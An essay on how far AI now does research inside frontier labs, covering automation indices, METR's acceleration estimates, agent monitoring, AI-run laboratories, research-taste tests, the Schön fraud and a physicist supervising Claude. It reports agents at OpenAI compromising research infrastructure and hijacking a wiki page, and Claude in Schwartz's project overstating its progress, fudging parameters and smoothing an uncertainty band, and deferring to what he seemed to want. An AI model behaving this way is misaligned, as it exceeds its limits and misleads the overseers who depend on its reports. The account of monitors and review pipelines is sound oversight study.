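Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, proposes a broader measure. Companies would report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic measures the first using Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy).

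Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" here corresponds to level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Someone who thinks of the leader of a laboratory could misunderstand the word "leads". Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) put it in quotation marks. In the sense applied to Claude, a long-serving technician leads the staining of slides, since the PI asks for stained slides and the technician does the rest.

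Anthropic built the index from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks and arranged them in a hierarchy whose most detailed tier has 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

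Using a second model stops Claude from grading its own investigation, but both models could share blind spots. For example, they might give too much credit for polished work that a person had to redo. The sample also depends on what people write down. A change in a program leaves a detailed record, but two senior researchers may drop a line of work over lunch without recording it, so the index could miss some of the decisions that people are most likely to make themselves.

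The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the exact level, because flaws in the method would matter less if they affected both months equally. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this as one of several similar projections in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work already automated, but the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest.

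### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI carries out research tasks well, research should go faster, and METR studied whether it does. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data about models, computing power and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators also interviewed roughly 15 employees. They took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave them free use of its models.

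METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

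The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR said that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. That would mean progress was twice as fast as before with AI's help, and would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast without it. In April, Anthropic had judged that AI was far from doubling the pace of progress. The two judgements are compatible, because METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

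Readers outside Anthropic can't check much of this. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR did publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models become more capable because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find ways to use that power more efficiently. If the two had contributed equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty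 about METR's estimate.

Finding those improvements takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter about equally, so their combined effect follows the same square-root formula Kwa used for code and other work. With the same computing power, researchers would have to get four times as much done to double the rate of improvement, and nine times as much to triple it. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she raised her estimate to about ten. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about twelve.

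If people and AI took strict turns, research could go ten times faster only if people did at most a tenth of the work, measured by the time it used to take. That tenth could cover choosing questions and judging results, but not much else.

For the fourth premise, how AI speeds up research matters more than how much. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, most of the speed-up comes from AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of this. METR is an outside group with unusual access, and its findings agree with the companies' own figures, which suggest that AI does a great deal of the research while people direct it.

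Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models carried little catastrophic risk, but says those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Neither threshold depends on who chooses the research, so a company could cross both while people still set every goal.

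### People set the score and AI finds the method

One AI safety project comes closer to a single PI with AI staff. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude work on weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers worry that people will one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this problem now, they use a small model in place of people. The small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels to see whether it can become better than the small one.

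Researchers score the result by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the small model's accuracy, C is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it learns from correct labels, and S is its accuracy when it learns from the small model's labels. If W is 60 percent, C is 80 percent and S is 65 percent, the larger model has recovered a quarter of the gap.

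Claude worked on methods for raising this score and recovered 97 percent of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week of work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the example, Claude's method would raise the larger model's accuracy to 79.4 percent, and the researchers' method would raise it to 64.6 percent.

In this project, people chose the problem and how to measure success, and Claude invented the methods. Claude's role went well beyond the kidney technician's, because inventing a method is part of design. In most laboratories, a postdoc who invented a method that worked four times as well as her PI's would be first author of the paper. The project is good evidence that AI can do the technical part of design, here better than two human researchers, without any say over the goal.

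It is also an unusually favourable case. Once researchers have written down a score, an agent can test many methods against it without asking anyone. The genome project had a similar advantage, but the kidney study had no such score. If the PI had asked an agent to reduce scarring in mice as much as possible, it might have found a very effective way to lower their blood pressure, which would have reduced the scarring without answering her question about the protein.

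A score can also leave out part of what people want. Suppose researchers ask an agent to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and measure this by how often the model agrees with false statements in a set of test conversations. The agent can lower that number while the model still flatters users elsewhere. Someone has to decide whether the test measures the behaviour that matters. The kidney PI made the same kind of decision when she wrote down what would convince her.

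### Whether agents stay within the request

An executor that invents its own methods has more chances to choose one the director would forbid. A bounded task has limits as well as a goal, so an agent that reaches the goal by breaking into another system has still gone outside its task.

On July 20, 2026, after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it trained models, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one stage of training on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the incident.

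Incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often. The company's monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. According to IT之家, it examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent, or one in 47,000. That is a low rate, but it comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month. Some were probably mistakes made during legitimate work, of the kind a technician might also make. The count also leaves out any dangerous actions the monitor failed to recognise.

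Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority, and AI systems handle the rest. Anthropic's rule of giving people only the top-ranked transcripts is sensible if the ranking is good, since people can't read 100,000 a week. But it means whether agents stay within human requests already depends largely on other AI systems.

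An ordinary laboratory might accept one blocked action in 47,000, since human technicians make mistakes far more often. But the agents work at a larger scale than any technical staff ever has, and a single agent with access to a company's training systems can do more harm than a technician working with stain. The second half of the fourth premise holds most of the time, but only with constant monitoring.

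### Which phases people still hold

The evidence on the six phases is best for building and running, where companies have detailed records, and thinnest for communication. Even so, the division of labour appears fairly consistent.

| Phase | What AI does | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choices within a task, including part of its plan | Priorities, computing power, whether to pause or release |
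| Design | Invents and compares methods | The problem and the measure of success |
| Build | Writes most of the code | Requests, corrections, approval |
| Run | Launches and watches experiments, fixes breakdowns | Limits on access, occasional intervention |
| Analyse | Processes data, finds the causes of failures | Which results to believe and pursue |
| Communicate | Drafts documents and reports | What to disclose or claim |

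People keep the most control over the first phase. OpenAI, for example, responded to the July incident by pausing its most valuable training, which was a decision about what to continue and where to put resources. In August, the company restricted its newest model, Astra, after finding that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent, and they moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Executors had no say in whether Astra's abilities justified the restriction. The people in charge also kept control of the last phase, at least on important matters. For instance, Anthropic decided what METR could publish about it.

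People keep a smaller but important role in design and analysis. They choose the comparison and judge the answer, as the kidney PI did, while AI now does much of the work a postdoc would have done in between. In these companies, AI also does most of the building and running, and people correct it. The change is much less complete outside computing. An agent can rewrite a training program overnight, but it still can't injure a mouse's kidney or tell whether cells look healthy.

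These systems are agents working under human goals. They are not tools in Karnofsky's original sense, because they carry out the actions they recommend, but they fit the broader definition of tool AI as long as they stay within the limits people set. The boundary between setting goals and carrying them out is already less clear than that definition suggests. Claude makes nearly a third of the planning decisions in an average coding session, and a goal such as "make this model less deceptive" leaves an agent to decide much of what counts as deception.

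OpenAI's managers might keep choosing the goals because they think people ought to decide, or because AI is not yet good enough at deciding. The second reason would weaken as AI's judgement improves, and in Anthropic's own tests Claude had begun to choose better next steps than the company's researchers at difficult points in their work.

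## Can AI also choose the research question?

The laboratory argument rests on the assumption that the PI is better than her staff at choosing goals. If an AI chose them better, keeping a person in charge would make the research worse, and laboratories might abandon the practice to stay competitive. Whether AI does choose better depends on the kind of choice. A PI decides what is worth knowing, for instance that kidney scarring deserves two years of her work and some public money. She chooses a question, such as whether one protein causes the scarring. Every week she also chooses next steps, such as whether to measure the mice's blood pressure again before ordering more mice.

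The rest of a project usually shows whether a next step was good, because the step serves a question that already exists. Judging the question itself is much harder, because the kidney study might work perfectly and still matter less than a study the PI never thought of. A question's worth depends on what people value, and a kidney specialist has no special knowledge of that. In practice, choosing a next step and choosing a question overlap. When the mice turned out to have low blood pressure, for example, the PI's next step could have changed the question.

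### AI in the PI's place

The Virtual Lab, which James Zou's group at Stanford and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, copies the structure of a human laboratory. A person gives it a problem. A language model acting as PI then decides which specialists the project needs, creates an agent for each one and leads their meetings, while another agent criticises the work. In its main test, the problem was to design molecules that bind to new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents chose to use nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and to modify four existing ones rather than design new ones. They also chose the software and produced 92 candidates. People made and tested these, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus.

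People also chose the virus and wrote the agenda for each meeting. The AI "PI" had about as much freedom as one of Jim's postdocs in the moth laboratory, who took a broad topic and narrowed it down.

Robin, an AI system that the non-profit FutureHouse announced in 2025, reversed the usual division of labour. People chose the disease, a common cause of blindness called dry age-related macular degeneration. Robin searched the literature, proposed that the disease might slow if certain cells in the eye cleared away debris faster, and suggested drugs to try. People grew the cells and ran the tests. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and picked ripasudil, a drug that doctors already used for glaucoma. The drug did speed up the clearing of debris, but the tests used cells in a dish, not patients.

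Ross King, whose robot Adam chose and ran its own experiments on yeast in the 2000s, reviews such systems in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). He lists Robin's need for people to do the physical work as one of its main limitations. For the laboratory argument, that need is Robin's most interesting feature, because the AI supplied the hypotheses and people served as the technical staff.

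In October 2026 a group at the Institute of Science Tokyo let AI agents choose the research question as well. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that studies diamond defects whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. Several "proposer" agents suggested questions without seeing one another's ideas. A PI agent running on GPT-6 judged the questions for novelty, logic and importance, and for whether the apparatus could test them.

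The PI agent rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours and accepted nothing from the first 17 batches. The same few ideas made up 52 of the proposers' first 56 fresh proposals. After a manager agent noticed the repetition and barred those ideas, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The PI agent eventually returned to an idea it had rejected, explained what was wrong with it and accepted a revised version. But its instructions for revisions were to choose the best candidate unless none was novel, feasible or impactful, so the rejections are better evidence of its judgement than the acceptance.

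The question it accepted was about calibration. Each spin responds to a pulse with its own small error, and nobody knows how those errors are distributed. How many pulse sequences does someone have to measure to predict how the spins will respond to every other sequence of up to L pulses? The revised proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements are enough. The PI agent then proved that the minimum is L² + 1. For sequences of up to three pulses, that reduces the number of measurements from 91 to 10.

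The agents were also careful with the evidence. The PI agent rejected the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same results. When the agents ran a better design, the measurements met all ten accuracy criteria the PI agent had set beforehand. But two control measurements failed because the signal had drifted during the morning and had jumped at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The PI agent called the run inconclusive and ordered another with the same criteria. The new run passed, giving 40.0 for a quantity that the theory predicted would be 39.7 and the rival methods predicted would be zero.

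People had still decided a great deal before the agents started, including that spins in diamond were worth studying. They built the apparatus, limited its voltage and power, and gave each agent its role and standards. Every proposal had to be a theoretical contribution to information science in which physics was essential, and had to make a prediction that the apparatus could test. The agents chose their question much as a new PhD student does in a laboratory with one instrument and a supervisor with firm preferences.

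King's 0-to-5 scale of scientific autonomy separates these cases. At level 4, a system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people set. At level 5, it identifies important problems by itself. The diamond laboratory comes close to level 4. King writes that current systems rarely decide independently which problems are important.

### Choosing the next step

These projects show that AI can pick a workable question, but they don't show whether a person would have picked a better one. Researchers often call judgement about which questions to pursue "research taste", and in 2026 several groups tried to measure it.

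Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of whether Claude models could propose better next steps than human researchers had taken. The company used records of sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64 percent.

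These figures come from moments that Anthropic deliberately chose because the researcher's move had gone badly, so a model could often do better just by suggesting something different. They therefore do not show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those win rates would win about 42 percent of the time. It would win half the time only if the researcher's move was weak in about 68 percent of moments.

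The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to imagine how the model's would have, since nobody tried it. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. A PI would still want advice from a model that often suggests a better course when she is about to make a mistake, though she wouldn't know in advance when that was.

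AI looks more capable in experiments on problems with a fixed score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from the programming. The model under test decides what to try and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. The standard for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by a human expert. A model that reaches the expert's score with half as much computing power for experiments is defined as having twice the taste. According to *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), AI's experimental taste has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds the expert standard.

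In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results, so human guidance may already add little on problems like these.

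*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found a less flattering result when it tested 14 models on forks in long tasks. On average, they chose correctly at about 51 percent of the research forks. That average includes several small, cheap models, so it is weak evidence of what the best ones can do.

### Choosing between projects

Choices between whole projects are harder to score, because nobody can carry out all the projects and compare them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers as the answer key. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart and came from researchers who felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with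 the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent.

With so few pairs, random guessing would often score 5 points above or below 50 percent, so even 60 percent is only weak evidence of any skill. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Models may struggle partly because they give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 percent of the time.

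Baig and colleagues' choice of pairs favours people, because they kept cases in which researchers' judgement was firm. Anthropic's choice of moments favoured the models, since it kept cases in which a researcher's judgement had failed. Before the discussions and filtering, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 percent, so on an ordinary pair of proposals they may not have shared much expert judgement for a model to match. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

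In political science, Hall and Myers compared the newest models' ideas with a leading scholar's published work. The models designed better studies than he had, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests question choice against a whole field. It froze the literature in four areas of computing at the end of 2025, had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared these with the papers the same communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short. They were better at finding the broad directions that people went on to pursue than at finding the concrete approaches, which seems to contradict Hall and Myers. But a proposal scores well if it resembles what people did next, so an agent would lose marks for finding a better method than the community's or an important question everyone else had missed.

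On this evidence, AI is close to or above expert level at choosing steps toward a measurable goal, but weaker at choosing among goals. Some of that weakness may come from the tests, since AI can hardly surpass people on a test that defines the right answer as what people prefer.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI solved some of the most important problems in mathematics in 2026, though this may not settle whether it can also choose the research question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 through 2025.

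But mathematicians had selected these problems long before any AI worked on them. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, David Hilbert included it in his list of problems in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof in 2000. When AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, it made little difference whether a person or a model had picked it, since anyone could have looked it up. The same is true of every problem near the top of djbinder's ranking, because a problem gets there only if many papers have already discussed it.

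A public list makes it easy to find a problem worth solving, but it doesn't show which problems someone could solve now. Choosing one is a hard and important decision for a human mathematician. People have spent whole careers on famous problems without success, and a good supervisor steers students away from them. The choice matters less for an AI company, because a failed attempt uses some computing power but doesn't ruin anyone's career. The company can set agents to work on the entire list and publish whatever succeeds, especially if a computer can check the proofs. The kidney PI has to choose a good question before she starts, because each attempt takes two years and a colony of mice.

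Thinking of the Riemann hypothesis is much closer than proving it to what a PI does when she chooses a question. King suggests that a mathematician might leave the search for a proof to AI but still choose the conjecture and explain why it matters. By this standard, the diamond laboratory's result is far less important than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but is better evidence about whether AI can choose a question, because Mansouri and colleagues had instructed the proposers not to take ideas from published discussions of open problems.

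### A lasting strength or a present tendency

Some scientists expect people to remain better at choosing questions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) accepts that AI can do much of what scientists now do and expects it to excel at step-by-step advances, but says that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". The best scientists notice important questions that nobody has asked yet, or change how a whole field thinks. The proposers in the diamond laboratory fit this view fairly well, since they produced dozens of proposals but very few different ideas.

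King agrees that, for now, people are comparatively good at choosing important questions and recognising when someone has framed a problem wrongly. But he calls these "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries", and he wants to give each task to whoever has shown the most competence at it. Like Branwen, he points to chess, where a human partner helped a weak program and could harm a strong one. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better than the person, human involvement often reduced performance. If that held for research questions, a PI who overruled an AI that chose questions better than she did would make her laboratory's work worse.

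In its report, Anthropic also suggests that AI may lack research taste only for a time and then acquire it, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. But Anthropic allows that matching a great researcher's judgement might take a new idea about how to build AI, rather than more data and computing power.

King is probably right that humans aren't guaranteed to keep their lead. The tests give no reason to think that AI's judgement will stop improving, and its choice of next steps improved noticeably in five months. But chess is a poor guide to how quickly the lead will disappear. A chess program can play millions of games and find out each time whether it won, whereas the value of a research question may take decades to emerge, and experts disagree about it even then. King also points out that a model trained on the scientific literature absorbs its fashions and omissions, and that one that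 reproduced the literature perfectly might never start a scientific revolution. He thinks designers can reduce this problem by combining systems with different training data and methods, and by running experiments when the systems disagree.

A funder could test whether AI can choose research questions by letting it choose them in some laboratories and PIs choose them in others, then comparing the results after ten years. But people would have to decide which results to compare. The laboratories where AI chose might produce more new drugs but benefit fewer patients, and the experiment could not show which matters more.

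### The right to choose

Even an AI that won every such comparison would not gain the right to choose the research question. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume from the start that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They still want people to decide which questions matter and what the answers mean. In their view, people partly form their community's values by arguing about them, so those values are not existing facts that an AI could discover. They compare this with an election. An AI might predict the winner with certainty, but its prediction could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

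One objection is that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI that gathered everyone's preferences might serve the public better. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that collects preferences and proposes research agendas, but they reply that the faults of the present system are a reason to include more people in the decision. They also admit that human direction can be slow and biased, and that narrow interests can capture it.

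The election argument is strongest for deciding what is worth knowing, such as whether to spend a health budget on kidney disease or malaria when either choice leaves some patients without help. It is much weaker for the kidney PI's choice of protein, because nobody votes on that now and few people would want to. Heidari and Mohseni themselves reserve full deliberation for important decisions and let people delegate many routine ones. They would leave goals and priorities to the public and its institutions, and hypotheses and methods to researchers. So an AI that was better at choosing proteins would threaten the PI's role more than the public's.

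*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) defends the scientist's role more firmly. It holds that posing the problem is by definition part of doing science, so a scientist can't delegate it however good the models become. That may be a fair definition, but it gives a funder little reason to hire a scientist. A charity that wants a treatment for kidney scarring might not mind whether a scientist or an AI posed the problem that led to it.

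Heidari and Mohseni have a further reason for keeping people involved, which does apply to the choice of protein. They assume that AI is good at research, but not that it shares human aims. As long as nobody can confirm an AI's aims without relying on AI, they want a check that doesn't depend on the system whose proposals it judges. They would let people adopt an AI's proposals if people set the standards for judging them, give their own reasons for accepting one, and keep real authority to reject any of them. A funding panel could meet the first condition by publishing its criteria. It would fail the other two if it approved each new proposal only because the previous forty had turned out well.

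## Can a director check work they could not have done?

A director can judge work by repeating it, checking it step by step, testing its consequences or trusting the executor's record, as a funding panel does when it approves a proposal because the last forty turned out well. The fifth premise of the laboratory argument, that directors can judge the work they get back, depends on which of these methods are practical for them.

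Suppose the sequencing facility tells the kidney PI that a second gene is twice as active in the mice that lack her protein. Repeating the measurement on fresh samples would cost about as much as the original work, and she would need another facility because she can't run the machines herself. Checking the analysis from the raw readings to the final figure would use no more mice, but it would take many hours and she would have to understand every step. Testing a consequence of the result often takes less work. If the gene is more active, the kidneys should probably contain more of whatever it produces, and a technician could measure that in a few days. But a false explanation can have true consequences. The mice without the protein scarred less, as the PI predicted, but they would also have scarred less if the protein affected only their blood pressure.

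Trusting the facility's record takes the director almost no effort, but forty good results in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. If each result has a 7 percent chance of being wrong, the facility still has about a 5 percent chance (0.93⁴⁰) of getting all forty right. The record is also worthless unless somebody checked the earlier results in another way, and it is weak evidence about how well the facility would do a new kind of task.

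### How often supervisors look at the data

Human supervisors rely heavily on trust. *Mentoring and Research Misconduct* (Wright, Titus and Cornelison, 2008) examined US government files on 45 trainees who had committed misconduct in biomedical or behavioural research, in cases closed between 1990 and 2004. Thirty-three of the trainees were postdocs, and most of the others were graduate students. Almost three-quarters of their mentors had not reviewed the source data, and two-thirds had not set standards for the work. *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (Brainard, 2008) reports that data were often missing and some trainees kept no laboratory notebooks, even in the laboratories of famous scientists.

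The study had no comparison group of honest trainees. If three-quarters of all mentors never look at raw data, we can't infer from the figure whether looking prevents fraud. The files also leave out undiscovered frauds, which are probably more common under mentors who don't look, and fabrications that an attentive mentor caught early and dealt with privately. These omissions bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

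In a Dutch survey of 6,800 researchers, those who had good mentors early in their careers were less likely to engage in questionable practices later, according to Research Professional News' *Well-mentored young researchers may be less likely to engage in misconduct*. However, the survey relied on researchers to report their own misconduct, and good mentoring involves much more than looking at data.

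Wright and colleagues wanted mentors to review raw data regularly. Frederick Grinnell, a cell biologist who founded a research ethics programme in Texas, thought such spot checks would be expensive and unnecessary. He routinely talked with the five trainees and workers in his laboratory about their data, so anyone who fabricated results would have had to keep up "an evolving fiction", in Brainard's phrase. Jim checked the work on moths in much the same way at his Wednesday meetings. The method relies on people finding it hard to keep inventing consistent answers. A language model can produce a plausible account of an experiment whenever someone asks for one, so conversation is probably a weaker check on AI.

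### Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs

Questions did not expose Jan Hendrik Schön either, a young physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. He seemed to have turned organic materials into superconductors, lasers and transistors the size of a single molecule. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days (Garisto, 2022, *Schön Scandal Report is Released*). In May 2002, after other physicists raised doubts, Bell Labs formed a committee of five scientists under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. The committee examined 24 allegations and concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of them (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). The disputed papers had 20 co-authors.

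Other people supplied the starting materials, but with minor exceptions Schön made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No co-author or colleague witnessed any of the most important results. He kept no systematic laboratory records and deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. No working devices remained. The committee therefore could not confirm or refute his discoveries directly.

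Bertram Batlogg, the respected physicist who led the research group, asked Schön for more data and experimental details and found the answers satisfactory, but they came from Schön, who had also produced the results. Schön applied a crucial insulating layer to his devices on a machine in Konstanz, Germany, where he had done his doctorate. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that several observers could not understand why Batlogg never went there to watch. John Singleton, a physicist at Oxford, told Farrar (2002), in *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research*, that if one of his postdocs had produced such results, he would have joined the postdoc in the laboratory that night. By contrast, Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, sent them to groups around the world and could not watch all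 of those groups make their measurements.

Several laboratories tried to repeat the work and failed. These failures did not settle the matter because results in the field depended heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample. Goodstein (2002) explains in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* that physicists did not regard a failure to reproduce a result in one sample as proof of anything. Managers at Bell Labs knew of some problems by autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor records.

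Physicists finally caught Schön by comparing his graphs. In spring 2002, some noticed that figures in different papers, supposedly from different experiments, looked suspiciously alike. The committee then recovered the plotted numbers from early drafts. In a paper on superconductivity in a plastic, one curve was another curve multiplied by 3.96 at every point except one, though random noise should have made real measurements differ. In another document, the results were so precise that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. In a third case, he had replaced part of the data with a mathematical function, and he told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

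None of this checking required the ability to make Schön's devices. A less skilled director can therefore catch a more skilled executor if she has his records and the two parts of his story contradict each other. But Schön was also careless. He could have avoided copied noise by adding new random numbers to each curve, which takes one line of code. Bell Labs responded to the scandal by requiring researchers to archive their computer files and mark changes, so that a reviewer could see earlier versions of the data.

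Beasley's committee cleared every co-author of misconduct and found that they had mostly met their professional responsibilities. It did not decide whether Batlogg had been critical enough of such extraordinary results, because it could find no widely accepted standard to judge him by. It also rejected the idea that every co-author is responsible for the whole of a joint project, and thought responsibility should depend on each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. Goodstein sympathised, because scientists collaborate when they have different skills, and they could not do so if each had to monitor the others' work. A PI whose collaborators are all AI systems has nobody to share the responsibility with.

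### A physicist supervises Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, accepted that responsibility for a paper in which Claude did every calculation. He supervised the project in the last two weeks of December 2025 and released the paper in January 2026. It concerns collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, which produce a spray of debris. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray. Physicists have measured its distribution very precisely, but the standard approximations produce nonsense at one kink in the distribution, known as the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there. He chose the problem because it resembled the projects he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear endpoint, and because he was confident he could solve it himself.

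Schwartz first asked leading AI models for the whole paper in a single request, and they all failed. He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 through the work under strict rules he set himself. He could give it only written instructions and could not edit its files. He could paste in calculations from other AI models but not his own. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the best parts into a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept a file for each task and a summary of each stage, so it could look up earlier results instead of holding them all in its working context.

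The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, but Schwartz had to watch Claude closely. Claude once reported that it was ready for the second stage when it had done only seven of the first stage's 14 tasks. By the end of the third day, it had written a 20-page draft with equations, graphs and references. The project took 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine.

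The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its graphs agree instead of looking for the mistakes causing the mismatch. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. If he pressed it on a point long enough, it tended to give the answer he seemed to want.

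After a few more days of corrections, Claude could find nothing else wrong, and Schwartz asked for a graph with an uncertainty band. The band shows how far off a prediction might be, and physicists usually calculate it by varying certain arbitrary settings and seeing how much the answer changes. Schwartz had specified three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one produced variations that were too large and left it out. It then decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted it to look better, much as Schön had done. The graph looked as a physicist would hope. Claude had not caught the problem in its own reviews. Schwartz found it only by digging into the work himself, and he realised that he would have to check every step.

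The worst mistake was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm it, but once he told Claude which part to rederive, Claude corrected it and redid the calculations that followed.

Schwartz also had to tell Claude which of the field's standard checks to run, and each check revealed more mistakes. One such check is whether a new formula agrees with a simpler, established calculation wherever the simpler one applies. A student who did not know how to do such a check might take two weeks, while Claude took about five minutes.

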